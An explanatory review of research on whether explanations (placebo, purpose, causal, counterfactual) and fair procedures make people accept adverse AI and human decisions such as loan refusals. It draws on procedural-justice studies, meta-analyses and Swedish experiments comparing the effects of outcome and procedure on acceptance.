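# Whether Explanations Make People Accept Adverse AI Decisions

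## What it means to explain a refusal and to accept one

Banks, employers, public agencies and online platforms use AI models to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare benefit, and which posts stay online. Many of these decisions are adverse, meaning that they deny a person something they wanted or impose a burden on them. That person is called the decision subject, as distinct from the loan officer or caseworker who operates the system. Lawyers, managers and computer scientists often assume that decision subjects accept an adverse decision more readily when the process is fair and someone gives them the reasons. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what counts as a reason and as acceptance.

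### One refusal, five notices

Carol Dempsey, an invented applicant, runs a flower stall and asks her bank for $12,000 to replace her van. The bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's probability of default and refuses anyone above 10 percent. Carol's estimate is 14 percent. She owes $8,500 on credit cards with a combined limit of $10,000, and with a lower balance she would have passed. Her letter begins "We are unable to offer you this loan", and the bank could continue it in several ways.

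| Version | What the bank writes next |
|---|---|
| No reason | Nothing |
| Placebo | "This is because your application did not qualify for approval." |
| Purpose | "We decline such applications to protect customers from debts they may struggle to repay." |
| Causal | "This is because you owe $8,500 on cards with a total limit of $10,000." |
| Counterfactual | "If you had owed $4,000 or less on your cards, we would have approved the loan." |

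An explanation is any statement to the decision subject about why or how the decision was made, so four of the five letters contain one. The letter with no reason reports only the outcome. A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but carries no information about the decision (Carol already knew she had not qualified). In a purpose explanation, which researchers call teleological, the bank states the goal of its rule but not how the rule works. A causal explanation names the facts of the case that led to the decision. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way.

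The placebo idea comes from social psychology. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, used the word "placebic" for a request to use a copying machine "because I have to make copies". Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, wrote an official equivalent in which an authority refuses a daycare place and adds only that it allocates places under the applicable regulations. They also wrote a version between the placebo and causal letters, which gave the general criteria for allocating places but did not explain how they applied to the family. Their causal and counterfactual letters included the same general criteria, so they were longer as well as more specific.

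Real notices do not always fit one type. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, an article by business-school researchers about their own experiments, gives the wording an online shopping platform used when it declined a purchase. The standard message gave "customer-related issues" as the reason, which is already close to a placebo. The purpose version added: "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers." Comparing the two therefore shows the effect of adding a purpose to a near-placebo explanation, rather than to no explanation.

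Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) defined counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In Carol's case, x is the set of facts in her application and f(x) is her estimated probability of default, and the bank refuses when f(x) > 0.10. A counterfactual is another set of facts, x′, for which f(x′) ≤ 0.10. Ideally, x′ differs from x as little as possible. The bank can find x′ by running altered applications through the model, without knowing how the model works inside. Paying off $4,500 of card debt and earning $9,000 more a year might each get Carol her van, but no formula can determine which is the smaller change for a florist. Wachter and colleagues suggest that giving a person several counterfactuals will often be more helpful than giving just one.

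They also list three things an explanation can do for a decision subject: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change next time. Acceptance is not one of them, and the second aim works against it. If Carol paid off her cards last month, the causal letter is the one that will make her call to contest the decision.

### From the notice to what people do

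Accepting a decision means being willing to live with it without contesting it. Carol could show acceptance in a survey answer or in what she does. After receiving the letter, she forms some understanding of why the bank refused her, judges whether the refusal was fair, and tells anyone who asks whether she accepts it. She might then complain, appeal, comply by paying down her cards, return to the bank next year, or take her account elsewhere.

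Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose a similar sequence in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* but have not yet tested it. In their framework, people use information about a system to form a mental model of how it works and what it relies on. They compare this model with their own norms to judge fairness, and that judgment contributes to acceptance. People may process a notice carefully or rely on surface cues, depending on their motivation and time, and a placebo could work only through surface cues. Acceptance can also affect the fairness judgment, so Carol may come to think the refusal was fair after resigning herself to it.

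An explanation can fail at any step. Carol may skim the letter, or feel that she understands it when she doesn't. *Unintended Effects of Algorithmic Transparency*, an article in consumer psychology, argues that just knowing an explanation is available can produce a false sense of understanding. She may understand the letter perfectly and be angrier for it, if she thinks card balances are a poor measure of a florist whose income arrives in spring. She may find the refusal fair and still fight it because she needs the van. What people say about a decision may also differ from what they do. Someone who accepts it in a survey may appeal anyway if appealing is free. Someone who is furious may do nothing because the appeal form is nine pages long, so silence is weak evidence of acceptance.

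Even if explanations improve perceived fairness, fairness increases acceptance, and acceptance changes behaviour, the effect shrinks at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better letter raises fairness ratings by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of fairness raises stated acceptance by 0.4, and that each standard deviation of acceptance changes behaviour by 0.3. If the letter works through no other route, its effect on behaviour is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about 63 people per group for fairness and about 4,400 per group for behaviour. A study large enough to detect the letter's effect on ratings can therefore be far too small to detect its effect on complaints.

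### Fairness, legitimacy and the difference between seeming and being

Organisational psychologists sort judgments of fairness into four kinds. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, such as whether someone with Carol's record should get this loan. Procedural justice concerns how the bank decided, for instance whether it used accurate data, treated all applicants by the same rule and let them correct mistakes. Interpersonal justice concerns politeness and respect. Informational justice concerns whether the explanation is specific, timely and true.

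Explaining a decision most directly affects informational justice, though it can also affect the other judgments. Carol learns from the causal letter that the bank looked at her card debt, so she knows something about the procedure and can ask whether she deserved the outcome. Studies do not always keep these judgments apart. Henning and Langenbach asked separately about the fairness of the decision and the fairness of the applicant's treatment, but averaged the two answers for their main analysis.

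Outcome favourability is whether the decision gives the person what they wanted, and it differs from all four. Carol's refusal is unfavourable even if it is just. Psychologists use the term "fair process effect" for cases where people react better to an outcome, especially a bad one, because they think the procedure was fair.

All of this concerns perceived fairness, and perceptions can be wrong. Lindermayr and colleagues point out that a system may meet a formal standard, such as equal approval rates for men and women, and still strike people as unjust. Conversely, Carol could find her letter entirely fair even if the bank's model turns down women more often than men with the same record, because she couldn't detect that pattern from one letter.

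Legitimacy can be divided the same way, into perceived and normative legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority or system is entitled to decide. Normative legitimacy is whether it is entitled to, whatever people believe. A survey of refused applicants can measure perceived legitimacy but can't establish normative legitimacy, which depends on legal and moral argument and on facts about the system, including how often it is wrong.

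### Opaque models and reasons produced afterwards

Carol's bank might use a scorecard that adds points for income, subtracts points for card debt, and compares the total with a pass mark. Carol could redo the sum herself. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow how it reaches its output. The bank might instead combine hundreds of decision trees, or use a neural network with millions of learned numbers. Such a model is opaque, because the effect of each fact depends on many others at once. The bank's engineers can print out every number and still not see why Carol came out at 14 percent. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that a model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosing the model would end the secrecy but do little to make a complex model easier to follow.

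The bank can copy the reason for a refusal straight off a scorecard. If it uses an opaque model, it has to run a second procedure after the decision, such as fitting a simpler model that imitates the first or estimating how much each fact contributed. The two methods might produce identical letters, and Carol would be unable to tell which one the bank had used.

A faithful explanation names what produced the decision, and reasons drawn from a model that imitates the original can fail to do this. Rudin argues that they must fail somewhere, because an imitation that always matched the original could replace it. An imitation can also reach the same answers from different facts. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a simpler model built on race could reproduce most of the predictions, and an "explanation"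 drawn from it would cite a fact the original never used. The reasons that language models write for their own answers raise the same problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests such reasons by whether they help other models predict how the first one will behave.

Researchers disagree about how to test faithfulness. One test keeps only the facts in the explanation and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another removes those facts and checks whether the result changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

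They also work through a case in which the choice of method matters to the applicant. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose them. The lender divides the gap between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant among the facts that differ, then reports those with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and high card balances add 4 points to the risk score when they occur together but nothing when either occurs alone, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint 4 points into 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. If the card balance was a clerical error, correcting it would take 4 points off the score, more than fixing either of the listed items, but the letter gives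 the applicant no prompt to check it.

Counterfactual explanations can also mislead applicants. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 by then will make no difference. With a complex model, either assumption can be false even if the advice was correct when the bank gave it. Günther and colleagues want lenders to print the range within which the advice holds.

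### Four kinds of study

In a vignette experiment, participants read about and rate a decision that does not affect them. Henning and Langenbach gave 4,250 people in Germany cases about an asylum seeker asking to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for daycare and a student applying for a master's programme. Different groups read different versions of the refusal, some with a human signature and some marked as fully automated, and rated its fairness on seven-point scales. When researchers assign versions at random, they can attribute differences in average ratings to the wording, and they can test many wordings cheaply. But the ratings come from onlookers, who had no refusal of their own to appeal.

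In a laboratory experiment with real stakes, participants experience the refusal themselves. The INSEAD researchers ran similar experiments online. People took a visual perception test, learned that they had made errors and, in some conditions, could try again. In others, they were given unexpected extra questions at the end and one of several explanations for the added work. The annoyance is real and the researchers control the conditions, but the annoyance is also small, because no ethics board would let them impose a serious loss such as taking away someone's van.

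Participants in a laboratory study do not necessarily have anything at stake. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had 30 people in a laboratory use a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother, so that the participants' own tastes would not interfere. Their more lasting contribution is the point that studies comparing a real explanation with no explanation also need a placebo group. Without one, researchers cannot separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of receiving any sentence with "because" in it.

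In randomised field experiments, the decisions are real and researchers record what people do. Langer and colleagues approached 120 people at a university copying machine, randomly assigned them to hear no reason, a placebo reason or a real one, and noted who let the experimenter go first. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis, which can affect tone of voice, and the people at the machine were granting a favour rather than receiving a refusal. The INSEAD team's platform added its purpose sentence to every seventh of 16,399 declined purchases, averaging about $164, and tracked who contacted customer support. Choosing every seventh purchase isn't random, but it works nearly as well unless something in the flow of purchases also repeats in sevens. Field experiments rarely reveal why people acted as they did. Customers who never contact support may have accepted the decision, given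 up or gone to a competitor, and the support log doesn't show which.

Observational studies compare people whose notices already differed for reasons outside the researchers' control. If bank branches that write fuller letters get fewer complaints, the letters may be responsible, or those branches may have kinder staff or refuse only hopeless applications. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but unrecorded ones may still bias the results. They accept this limitation because observational data can follow people for years and can cover mortgages, disability benefits and dismissals, where few institutions would let anyone randomly assign the reasons people are given.

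## How fair process and reasons soften bad outcomes in human decisions

Most research on fair process concerns decisions people make about each other, and it began with court trials. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that the parties to a dispute react to the procedure as well as the verdict. They distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before the decision, from decision control, a say in the decision itself. Carol would have some process control if the bank let her send in next spring's wedding orders, but she would have decision control only if the bank needed her agreement.

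Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, describe a typical experiment from the years that followed. In 1978, LaTour had 99 male students each play a company president on trial. Some chose their own lawyer, while others shared one court-appointed lawyer with the other side. The students who chose their lawyer viewed the trial and the verdict more favorably, and the difference was larger among those who lost.

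Other researchers soon added to the list of what makes a procedure fair. Leventhal and colleagues proposed in 1980 that it should be consistent, accurate, ethical, free of self-interest, open to correction and representative of everyone concerned. Later in the decade, Bies and his co-authors added the decision-maker's conduct, including whether they give clear and adequate reasons. Researchers therefore came to study explanations as one part of a fair process, and many of the studies below count a good explanation as a fair procedure.

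Lind and Tyler concluded in a 1988 review of the field that procedures most strongly affect attitudes to institutions and authorities, and have weaker effects on how people feel about a particular outcome. Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, tested this on 217 employees of an American factory, five months after their annual raises. Satisfaction with the raise depended more on the perceived fairness of the amount, while trust in the supervisor and commitment to the company depended more on the perceived fairness of the procedure. By analogy, a fair procedure might leave Carol just as unhappy about her van but still willing to keep her account.

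An earlier survey of more than 2,000 federal employees found a larger gap, with measures of procedure explaining 21 percent of the variation in how employees rated their supervisors and measures of outcome explaining 3 percent. Folger and Konovsky distrust that comparison because one of the "procedural" questions asked whether the employee's last rating was roughly what it should have been, which is a question about the outcome. But their own survey measured everything at once, so employees who already trusted their supervisor may have remembered the procedure as fairer.

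### When the procedure matters most

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples to see how outcomes and procedures combine. The usual finding was that the fairness of the procedure made more difference to people who had received a bad outcome. A short equation describes the pattern:

reaction = a + bO + cP + dOP

O is 1 if the outcome is favourable and 0 if it is not, and P is 1 if the procedure is fair and 0 if it is not. The constant a is the reaction to a bad outcome from an unfair procedure. A good outcome adds b when the procedure is unfair, and a fair procedure adds c when the outcome is bad. The last term counts only when the outcome is good and the procedure is fair. If d is negative, the two together improve the reaction by less than b + c. With the invented values a = 2, b = 3, c = 2 and d = −1.5, the reactions are:

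| | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure | Gain from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refused | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Loan approved | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 5.5 | 0.5 |

A fair procedure improves a refused applicant's reaction by 2 points and an approved applicant's by half a point. Equivalently, approval improves the reaction by 3 points under an unfair procedure but by only 1.5 under a fair one. Both patterns follow from the negative d, although researchers sometimes present them as separate findings. In this example people still prefer an unfair approval to a fair refusal, but the numbers are invented and can't show how far real outcomes outweigh real procedures.

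Some of the studies behind the pattern measured behavior as well as opinions. Greenberg paid 102 students for clerical work and gave them a chance to take money they had not earned. They stole most when he underpaid them and also gave them a poor reason for the amount or treated them coldly. Another study surveyed 106 psychologists who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. The quality of the editor's explanation was more closely related to how fair the decision seemed among authors who were rejected than among those invited to revise. The pattern also appeared in samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

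The review shows that the pattern is common but not how strong it is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, because the studies measured things as different as theft, job performance and trust. Their main table lists studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, and some of those studies tested many interactions. In data on 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them, 5 of the 18 interactions tested were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss the studies that found no interaction, or the opposite one, mostly in a footnote.

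Brockner and Wiesenfeld also consider whether the rating scales produce the pattern. On one of LaTour's nine-point measures, students who won under the unfair procedure already averaged 8.83, so a fair procedure could hardly have raised their ratings. The losers averaged 1.45 and had plenty of room to rise. A negative d would then reflect the scale's upper limit more than the students' reactions. But on other measures in the same experiment, winners under the unfair procedure averaged closer to 5, and the interaction still appeared. They found few other studies in which ratings came near the top, so the scale probably explains only a small part of the pattern.

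The equation may fail when an outcome is bad enough. Brockner and Wiesenfeld suspect that courteous, well-explained layoffs would still wreck morale if the company gave its former employees no severance pay or other help. They also worry that managers will conclude from the research that outcomes don't matter as long as the procedure seems fair. Even in the invented example, a fair procedure only halves the effect of the outcome.

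Courts are a harder test of the fair process effect than laboratories, because defendants have much more to lose than students do. Ansems, van den Bos and Mak (2021), in *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, surveyed 198 defendants after their hearings in Dutch criminal courts. About four in five had received a sentence or other sanction. Those who thought the procedure fairer trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling, regardless of how they judged their outcomes. This is good evidence of a fair process effect where the stakes are real, but it is correlational and does not show that the effect depends on the outcome being bad.

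### Why a fair procedure might help

Researchers disagree about why fairness makes bad outcomes easier to accept. Their theories are about how people treat each other, so applying them to a machine is extrapolation, but the implications differ enough to be worth working out.

According to Thibaut and Walker, people value a fair procedure as a way to control outcomes, because it tends to give them better results, if not this time then later. Brockner and Wiesenfeld illustrate this with a year-long pay freeze at a manufacturing plant. Half of the 173 employees in the study attended workshops about how management had reached the decision and why it had applied the freeze to everyone. Employees whom the freeze hurt more trusted management less if they had not attended, but financial hardship was unrelated to trust among those who had. Perhaps the workshops persuaded employees that better years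 would follow. But this account has difficulty explaining why the same interaction appears in one-off laboratory sessions, where participants have no later outcomes to look forward to.

If control is what matters, Carol should care whether she can submit evidence, correct mistakes and expect the same rule next year, rather than whether a machine makes the decision. A model may be more consistent than a group of loan officers. The counterfactual letter should help her most because it gives her some control over her next application, and a placebo should have no effect.

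Lind and Tyler thought this account was incomplete. In their group-value theory, people care about procedures because fair treatment shows that a group respects them, which supports their self-esteem. Greenberg's underpaid students fit this theory better than the first account, because the experimenter's manner affected how much they stole even though it could not change their pay. Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest that the theory applies best to people who do not urgently need money, so it may not apply to a florist without a van.

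A model can neither respect Carol nor look down on her, so she might learn nothing about her standing from its decision. The fairness of the procedure should then matter less to her than it would with a human decider. Or she might take the automation as a sign that the bank didn't think she was worth ten minutes of a loan officer's time. In that case, a human signature on the letter should make the outcome easier to accept, even if the person who signed it didn't change the decision.

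People often have to deal with authorities whose trustworthiness they can't check. According to fairness heuristic theory, they rely on signs of fairness instead. McCarthy, Bauer and colleagues (2017), in *Using pre-test explanations to improve test-taker reactions*, add that early information has the most influence. Van den Bos and colleagues had seen this in experiments with Dutch students who took an estimation test. Learning how accurately the experimenters had graded the test affected students more if they learned it before their result. If they learned it afterwards, it affected only those who had failed.

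Few customers know whether to trust a bank's model, so this theory implies that they will rely heavily on signs of fairness when the system is new and less once they know its record. A sentence about the procedure should do more to help customers accept a refusal if it appears on the application form than if it appears in the refusal itself. A placebo explanation could work as well, at least for a while, because a sign of fairness doesn't have to contain any information.

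Folger's account concerns the alternatives people imagine. In its later form, fairness theory, which he developed with Cropanzano, people blame a decision-maker when they think that another decision would have left them better off, that the decision-maker could have acted differently, and that he or she should have. Romero (2004), in *The impact of explanations in rejection letters on perceptions of fairness*, explains how a good reason can remove one of these thoughts. For example, a boss who had no money for raises could not have given one, however much the employee deserved it.

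With machines, the "could" is ambiguous. Given Carol's data, the model could only have produced 14 percent, so if she considers only the model, she has nobody to resent. But the bank chose the model and set the limit at 10 percent, and if she considers those choices, she has as much reason for resentment as before. The counterfactual letter also poses a problem for the theory, because it makes a better outcome very easy to imagine, which should increase her resentment, but directs her attention to her own card balance and away from anything the bank did.

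Brockner and Wiesenfeld think each account may be right under different conditions, but in 1996 they found few studies that tested one against another. In *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) found a similar gap in research on explanations, where many studies had measured effects but few had examined the psychology behind them.

### What giving reasons adds

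Workplace researchers sort explanations by how much responsibility the speaker accepts. Bobocel and Zdaniuk define an excuse as admitting that the event was bad but denying responsibility for it, as when a manager blames a budget cut. In a justification, the manager accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was less bad than it looks or served a higher goal. In an apology, the manager admits both the responsibility and the harm. Carol's purpose letter is a justification, since the bank claims to have refused her for her own protection. Her causal letter fits none of these types because it describes her finances without mentioning the bank's responsibility. Evidence about excuses and justifications therefore applies only partly to the reasons lenders draw from a model.

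Experiments in the 1980s found that giving people reasons can reduce their anger. Folger and his colleagues changed the rules of a task so that all 60 participants got a bad outcome, and led half of them to believe they would have done better under the old rules. Those participants were angrier and more resentful, unless the experimenter gave a good reason for the change. Bies and Shapiro showed business students several cases of questionable conduct by a manager. The students judged him fairer when they also read an excuse.

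*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected judgments of fairness and whether people cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. The benefits were larger after unfavourable outcomes, as the equation with a negative d would predict. They were also larger for excuses than for justifications. Fairness theory can explain this second difference, because a believable excuse shows that the manager could not have acted otherwise, while a justification leaves room for the employee to argue about whether the manager should have.

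According to *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a summary in the trade magazine PLANSPONSOR that relies on a Reuters Health report, employees were about 43 percent less likely to retaliate after an adequate explanation, while an inadequate one might be worse than none. Shaw and colleagues counted anger, blame and stress as retaliation, along with theft and complaints, so the figure does not mean 43 percent fewer complaints. Many field studies in this literature also relied on employees' own judgment of whether they had received an adequate explanation. If employees who accepted a decision were more likely to call its explanation adequate, these studies overstate the effect of explanations.

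Evidence on hiring is closer to Carol's case because the organisation is turning away an outsider. In *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions*, Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues (2009) analysed 26 samples with 3,481 participants, all from experiments or near-experiments. Explanations improved applicants' views of the organisation and of the fairness of its selection process. The effect on perceived fairness was larger in the field than in the laboratory, which is reassuring because participants lose nothing from a fictional rejection.

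The two meta-analyses differ on bad outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues report that Truxillo and colleagues found excuses and justifications helpful whether or not the applicant succeeded. Timing may account for part of the difference. Truxillo and colleagues found that explanations also raised motivation and scores on cognitive tests, so some applicants must have received them before the test, when no one had yet been rejected. It remains unclear whether explanations help unsuccessful job applicants more than successful ones.

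In *Improving applicants' reactions to rejection letters*, Gilliland, Groth and colleagues (2001) used fairness theory to write rejection letters. One paragraph described the qualifications of the person who got the job, to make it harder for the reader to imagine getting it instead. Another described a hiring freeze, to show that the employer could not have hired anyone. A third defended the selection method as consistent and relevant to the job, to suggest that the employer had acted as it should. In 2025, other researchers adapted this design to AI decisions.

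In their first study, volunteers from a jury pool imagined that they had lost one job and applied for another. Describing the successful candidate improved their ratings of how fair the outcome, the procedure and their personal treatment were. Defending the selection method alone improved none of these ratings. In another study, business students read letters with every combination of the three paragraphs. Here, defending the method improved only the ratings of procedure and treatment. Letters with two of the paragraphs did better than letters with one, but adding the third did not further improve the ratings of outcome or treatment.

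The remaining study used a real refusal. A university in the American Southwest had frozen a post after 254 people applied for it. Every applicant was told that the university was unable to hire, but only half of the letters gave the reason, in a few sentences. The applicants who read about the freeze rated the process as fairer and were more than twice as likely to apply for a later position. Fairness may not explain that difference, because applicants who learned that a budget had ended the search also learned that nobody had judged them inadequate and that their chances next time might be good, which could be reason enough to reapply.

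Romero tried a similar experiment at a large company in the American Midwest. The company emailed 1,069 rejected applicants one of four letters: its standard one, or a version that added a defence of the selection method, an account of the conditions that prevented hiring, or both. A week later Romero posted them a survey. The content of the letter had no detectable effect on fairness ratings or on willingness to recommend the company. But only 160 people replied, so each comparison of letters with and without a given paragraph was between groups of about 80. A study of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one. These applicants had also been rejected at the first résumé screening, and some may barely have remembered the email by the time the survey came. Romero's result does not refute Gilliland and colleagues'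 finding, but it suggests that some letters may not have the effect they found.

### When a fair process hurts

A fair procedure can make a refusal harder to bear, because the person turned down may have nobody to blame but herself. After an unfair one, she can blame the procedure. In experiments by Schroth and Shah, students took a test of managerial potential and received good or bad results. The results affected self-esteem more among students who believed the procedure was fair than among those who believed it was unfair. For measures like self-esteem, d is positive, the reverse of the usual pattern.

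In *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002) looked for the reversal outside the laboratory. They asked 276 police officers in an American city to recall a recent encounter with another officer and to rate its outcome, the other officer's fairness and their own self-esteem, all on nine-point scales. Better outcomes went with higher self-esteem when the other officer had been fair, but there was no significant relation when the other officer had been unfair. If the researchers centred the ratings on their averages, as is usual, their coefficients imply that each extra point of outcome favourability went with about 0.16 points more self-esteem under high fairness and about 0.02 points more under low fairness. These differences are small, and the whole model explained 3 percent of the variation in self-esteem.

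A positive d could mean that fairness lowers the self-esteem of people with bad outcomes, or only that it raises the self-esteem of people with good ones. Brockner and colleagues note that some studies, including Schroth and Shah's, have found that people who receive bad news think less of themselves after a fair procedure than after an unfair one. This creates a conflict for managers, because the fair procedure that keeps a rejected employee loyal to the company may also lower her confidence.

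The reversal can extend beyond self-esteem. In laboratory experiments that Ansems and colleagues describe, participants who received a bad outcome and felt strongly evaluated were less inclined to protest when the procedure was unfair than when it was fair. A credit decision also evaluates the applicant, so Carol could conceivably protest less against a careless bank than against a careful one. Ansems and colleagues looked for a reversal among their Dutch defendants, especially those who often experienced discrimination and might have welcomed a reason to blame the court, but did not find one. Even those defendants were less inclined to protest when they thought the hearing had been fair.

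## How much the outcome outweighs the procedure

Surveys like the one of Dutch defendants show that people who think a procedure was fair are more willing to accept its result, but they don't show how much acceptance would increase if a court or a bank changed its procedure. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that it would not increase much, because acceptance depends mainly on whether people get the outcome they wanted.

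A 2009 review of 500 journal articles on procedural fairness found only 52 that reported experiments altering the procedure itself, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. So the reviewers ran 27 main experiments and one later check of their own, all in Sweden and all about decisions that bind a whole group.

Eighteen of the 27 experiments used vignettes. In most of these, participants read about a proposal to ban religious symbols in local schools and said whether they supported it. They then learned who had made the decision (citizens in a referendum, elected politicians or expert administrators) and what it was. Some versions kept one procedure and varied a detail, such as election turnout. In the other nine, which were field experiments, researchers gave high-school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend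 on a party, and varied how each class decided. In all 27, participants rated on seven-point scales how fair the process had been and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision".

### Four paths to acceptance

Esaiasson and colleagues put the procedure, the outcome, perceived fairness and acceptance into one path model, a set of linked regressions in which each path is a coefficient. As in the earlier equation, O is 1 for a favourable outcome and P is 1 for the fairer procedure, here the one they expected people to find fairer. F is perceived fairness and Y is acceptance, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

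F = constant + A·P + C·O

Y = constant + B·F + D·O + E·P

Path A runs from the actual procedure to perceived fairness, and path B from perceived fairness to acceptance. Path C runs from the outcome to perceived fairness, because people who lose may judge the process to be less fair. Path D runs directly from the outcome to acceptance. Path E is any effect of the procedure on acceptance that bypasses perceived fairness, and under the theory it should be about zero. The total effect of the procedure is therefore A × B + E, and the total effect of the outcome is C × B + D.

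The first experiment, E1, compared a referendum on religious symbols with a decision by expert administrators. The researchers recruited 312 adult travellers at Gothenburg's central station. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness went with 0.378 more acceptance, so the referendum's indirect effect on acceptance was 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108. Its direct effect was −0.011, which makes the total 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.323 directly. It also raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which added 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074, for a total of 0.397. On the original seven-point scale, the referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 points and the preferred outcome raised it by about 2.4.

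Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's total effect as "consistently about twice as strong" as the procedure's, but their full results show a larger gap. The averages below weight the 27 experiments equally.

| Path | E1 | Average of 27 | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: procedure to perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.12 | 19 |
| B: perceived fairness to acceptance | 0.378 | 0.42 | 27 |
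| C: outcome to perceived fairness | 0.196 | 0.23 | 25 |
| D: outcome directly to acceptance | 0.323 | 0.24 | 26 |
| Total effect of the procedure | 0.097 | 0.04 | 7 |
| Total effect of the outcome | 0.397 | 0.33 | 27 |

The ratio of the outcome's effect to the procedure's is about four to one in E1 and nearly eight to one on average. It comes close to two to one in only three experiments. In one of these, a class voted on the money, and the experimenters then favoured the losing side by making everyone vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 lower than in classes whose first vote stood, the second-largest procedural effect of the 27. Most of the other experiments compared two respectable procedures. For example, replacing experts with elected politicians rarely affected acceptance.

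The later check used a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults and a current dispute over whether towns should be able to ban begging. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.416. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the local council raised it by 0.024, which was not statistically significant. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reports a similar result from two survey experiments on the general population. Respondents found a decision much more acceptable when they got the outcome they wanted, while having influence over the decision generally made no difference.

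The outcome may outweigh the procedure by less in real decisions than in hypothetical ones. The outcome's average effect was 0.39 in the Swedish vignettes but 0.21 in the classrooms, where students won or lost real money. In two vignettes that used the same choice the classes faced, between charity and a party, the effect was above 0.5. Perhaps people overestimate how much a loss will bother them, or perhaps twenty minutes of discussion with classmates makes it bother them less. Even in the classrooms, though, the procedure's average effect was only 0.02.

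### Actual and perceived procedure

In the Swedish experiments, changing the procedure raised acceptance by 0.04. This is about a tenth of the 0.42 increase that Esaiasson and colleagues found went with each unit of perceived fairness. A bank that wanted fewer complaints from Carol and other refused applicants might therefore overestimate how much a better procedure would help if it relied on a survey with the same result.

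Part of the gap arises because managers can change a procedure but can't directly change what people think of it. On average, the fairer procedure raised perceived fairness by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even if the 0.42 were entirely causal, acceptance would rise by only about 0.05. The outcome affected perceived fairness twice as much as the procedure did. Carol will probably think less of the bank's process than the approved florist across the street does, although the same model assessed them both. In a survey that pools approved and rejected applicants, perceived fairness and acceptance will rise together, partly because getting the loan raises both.

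Surveying only refused applicants, or adjusting for the outcome, removes that problem, but researchers still can't randomly assign how fair people perceive a procedure to be. An easy-going applicant may rate both the process and the decision highly, and accepting a decision can also make the process seem fairer. Either would make B larger than the true effect of fairness on acceptance. Esaiasson and colleagues admit that assuming a one-way effect from fairness to acceptance is probably too simple, and that people may not clearly separate the two.

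One of their experiments shows that measuring only perceived fairness can make a procedure look successful when it barely changes acceptance. They asked 180 high-school students about a rule allowing teachers to confiscate noisy phones. A direct vote raised perceived fairness by 0.279, almost as much as the referendum in E1, which implies a gain in acceptance of 0.122 through fairness. But E, the vote's remaining effect on acceptance, was −0.104, so acceptance rose by only 0.018. If B, the estimated effect of fairness on acceptance, was inflated, the negative E may just offset that error.

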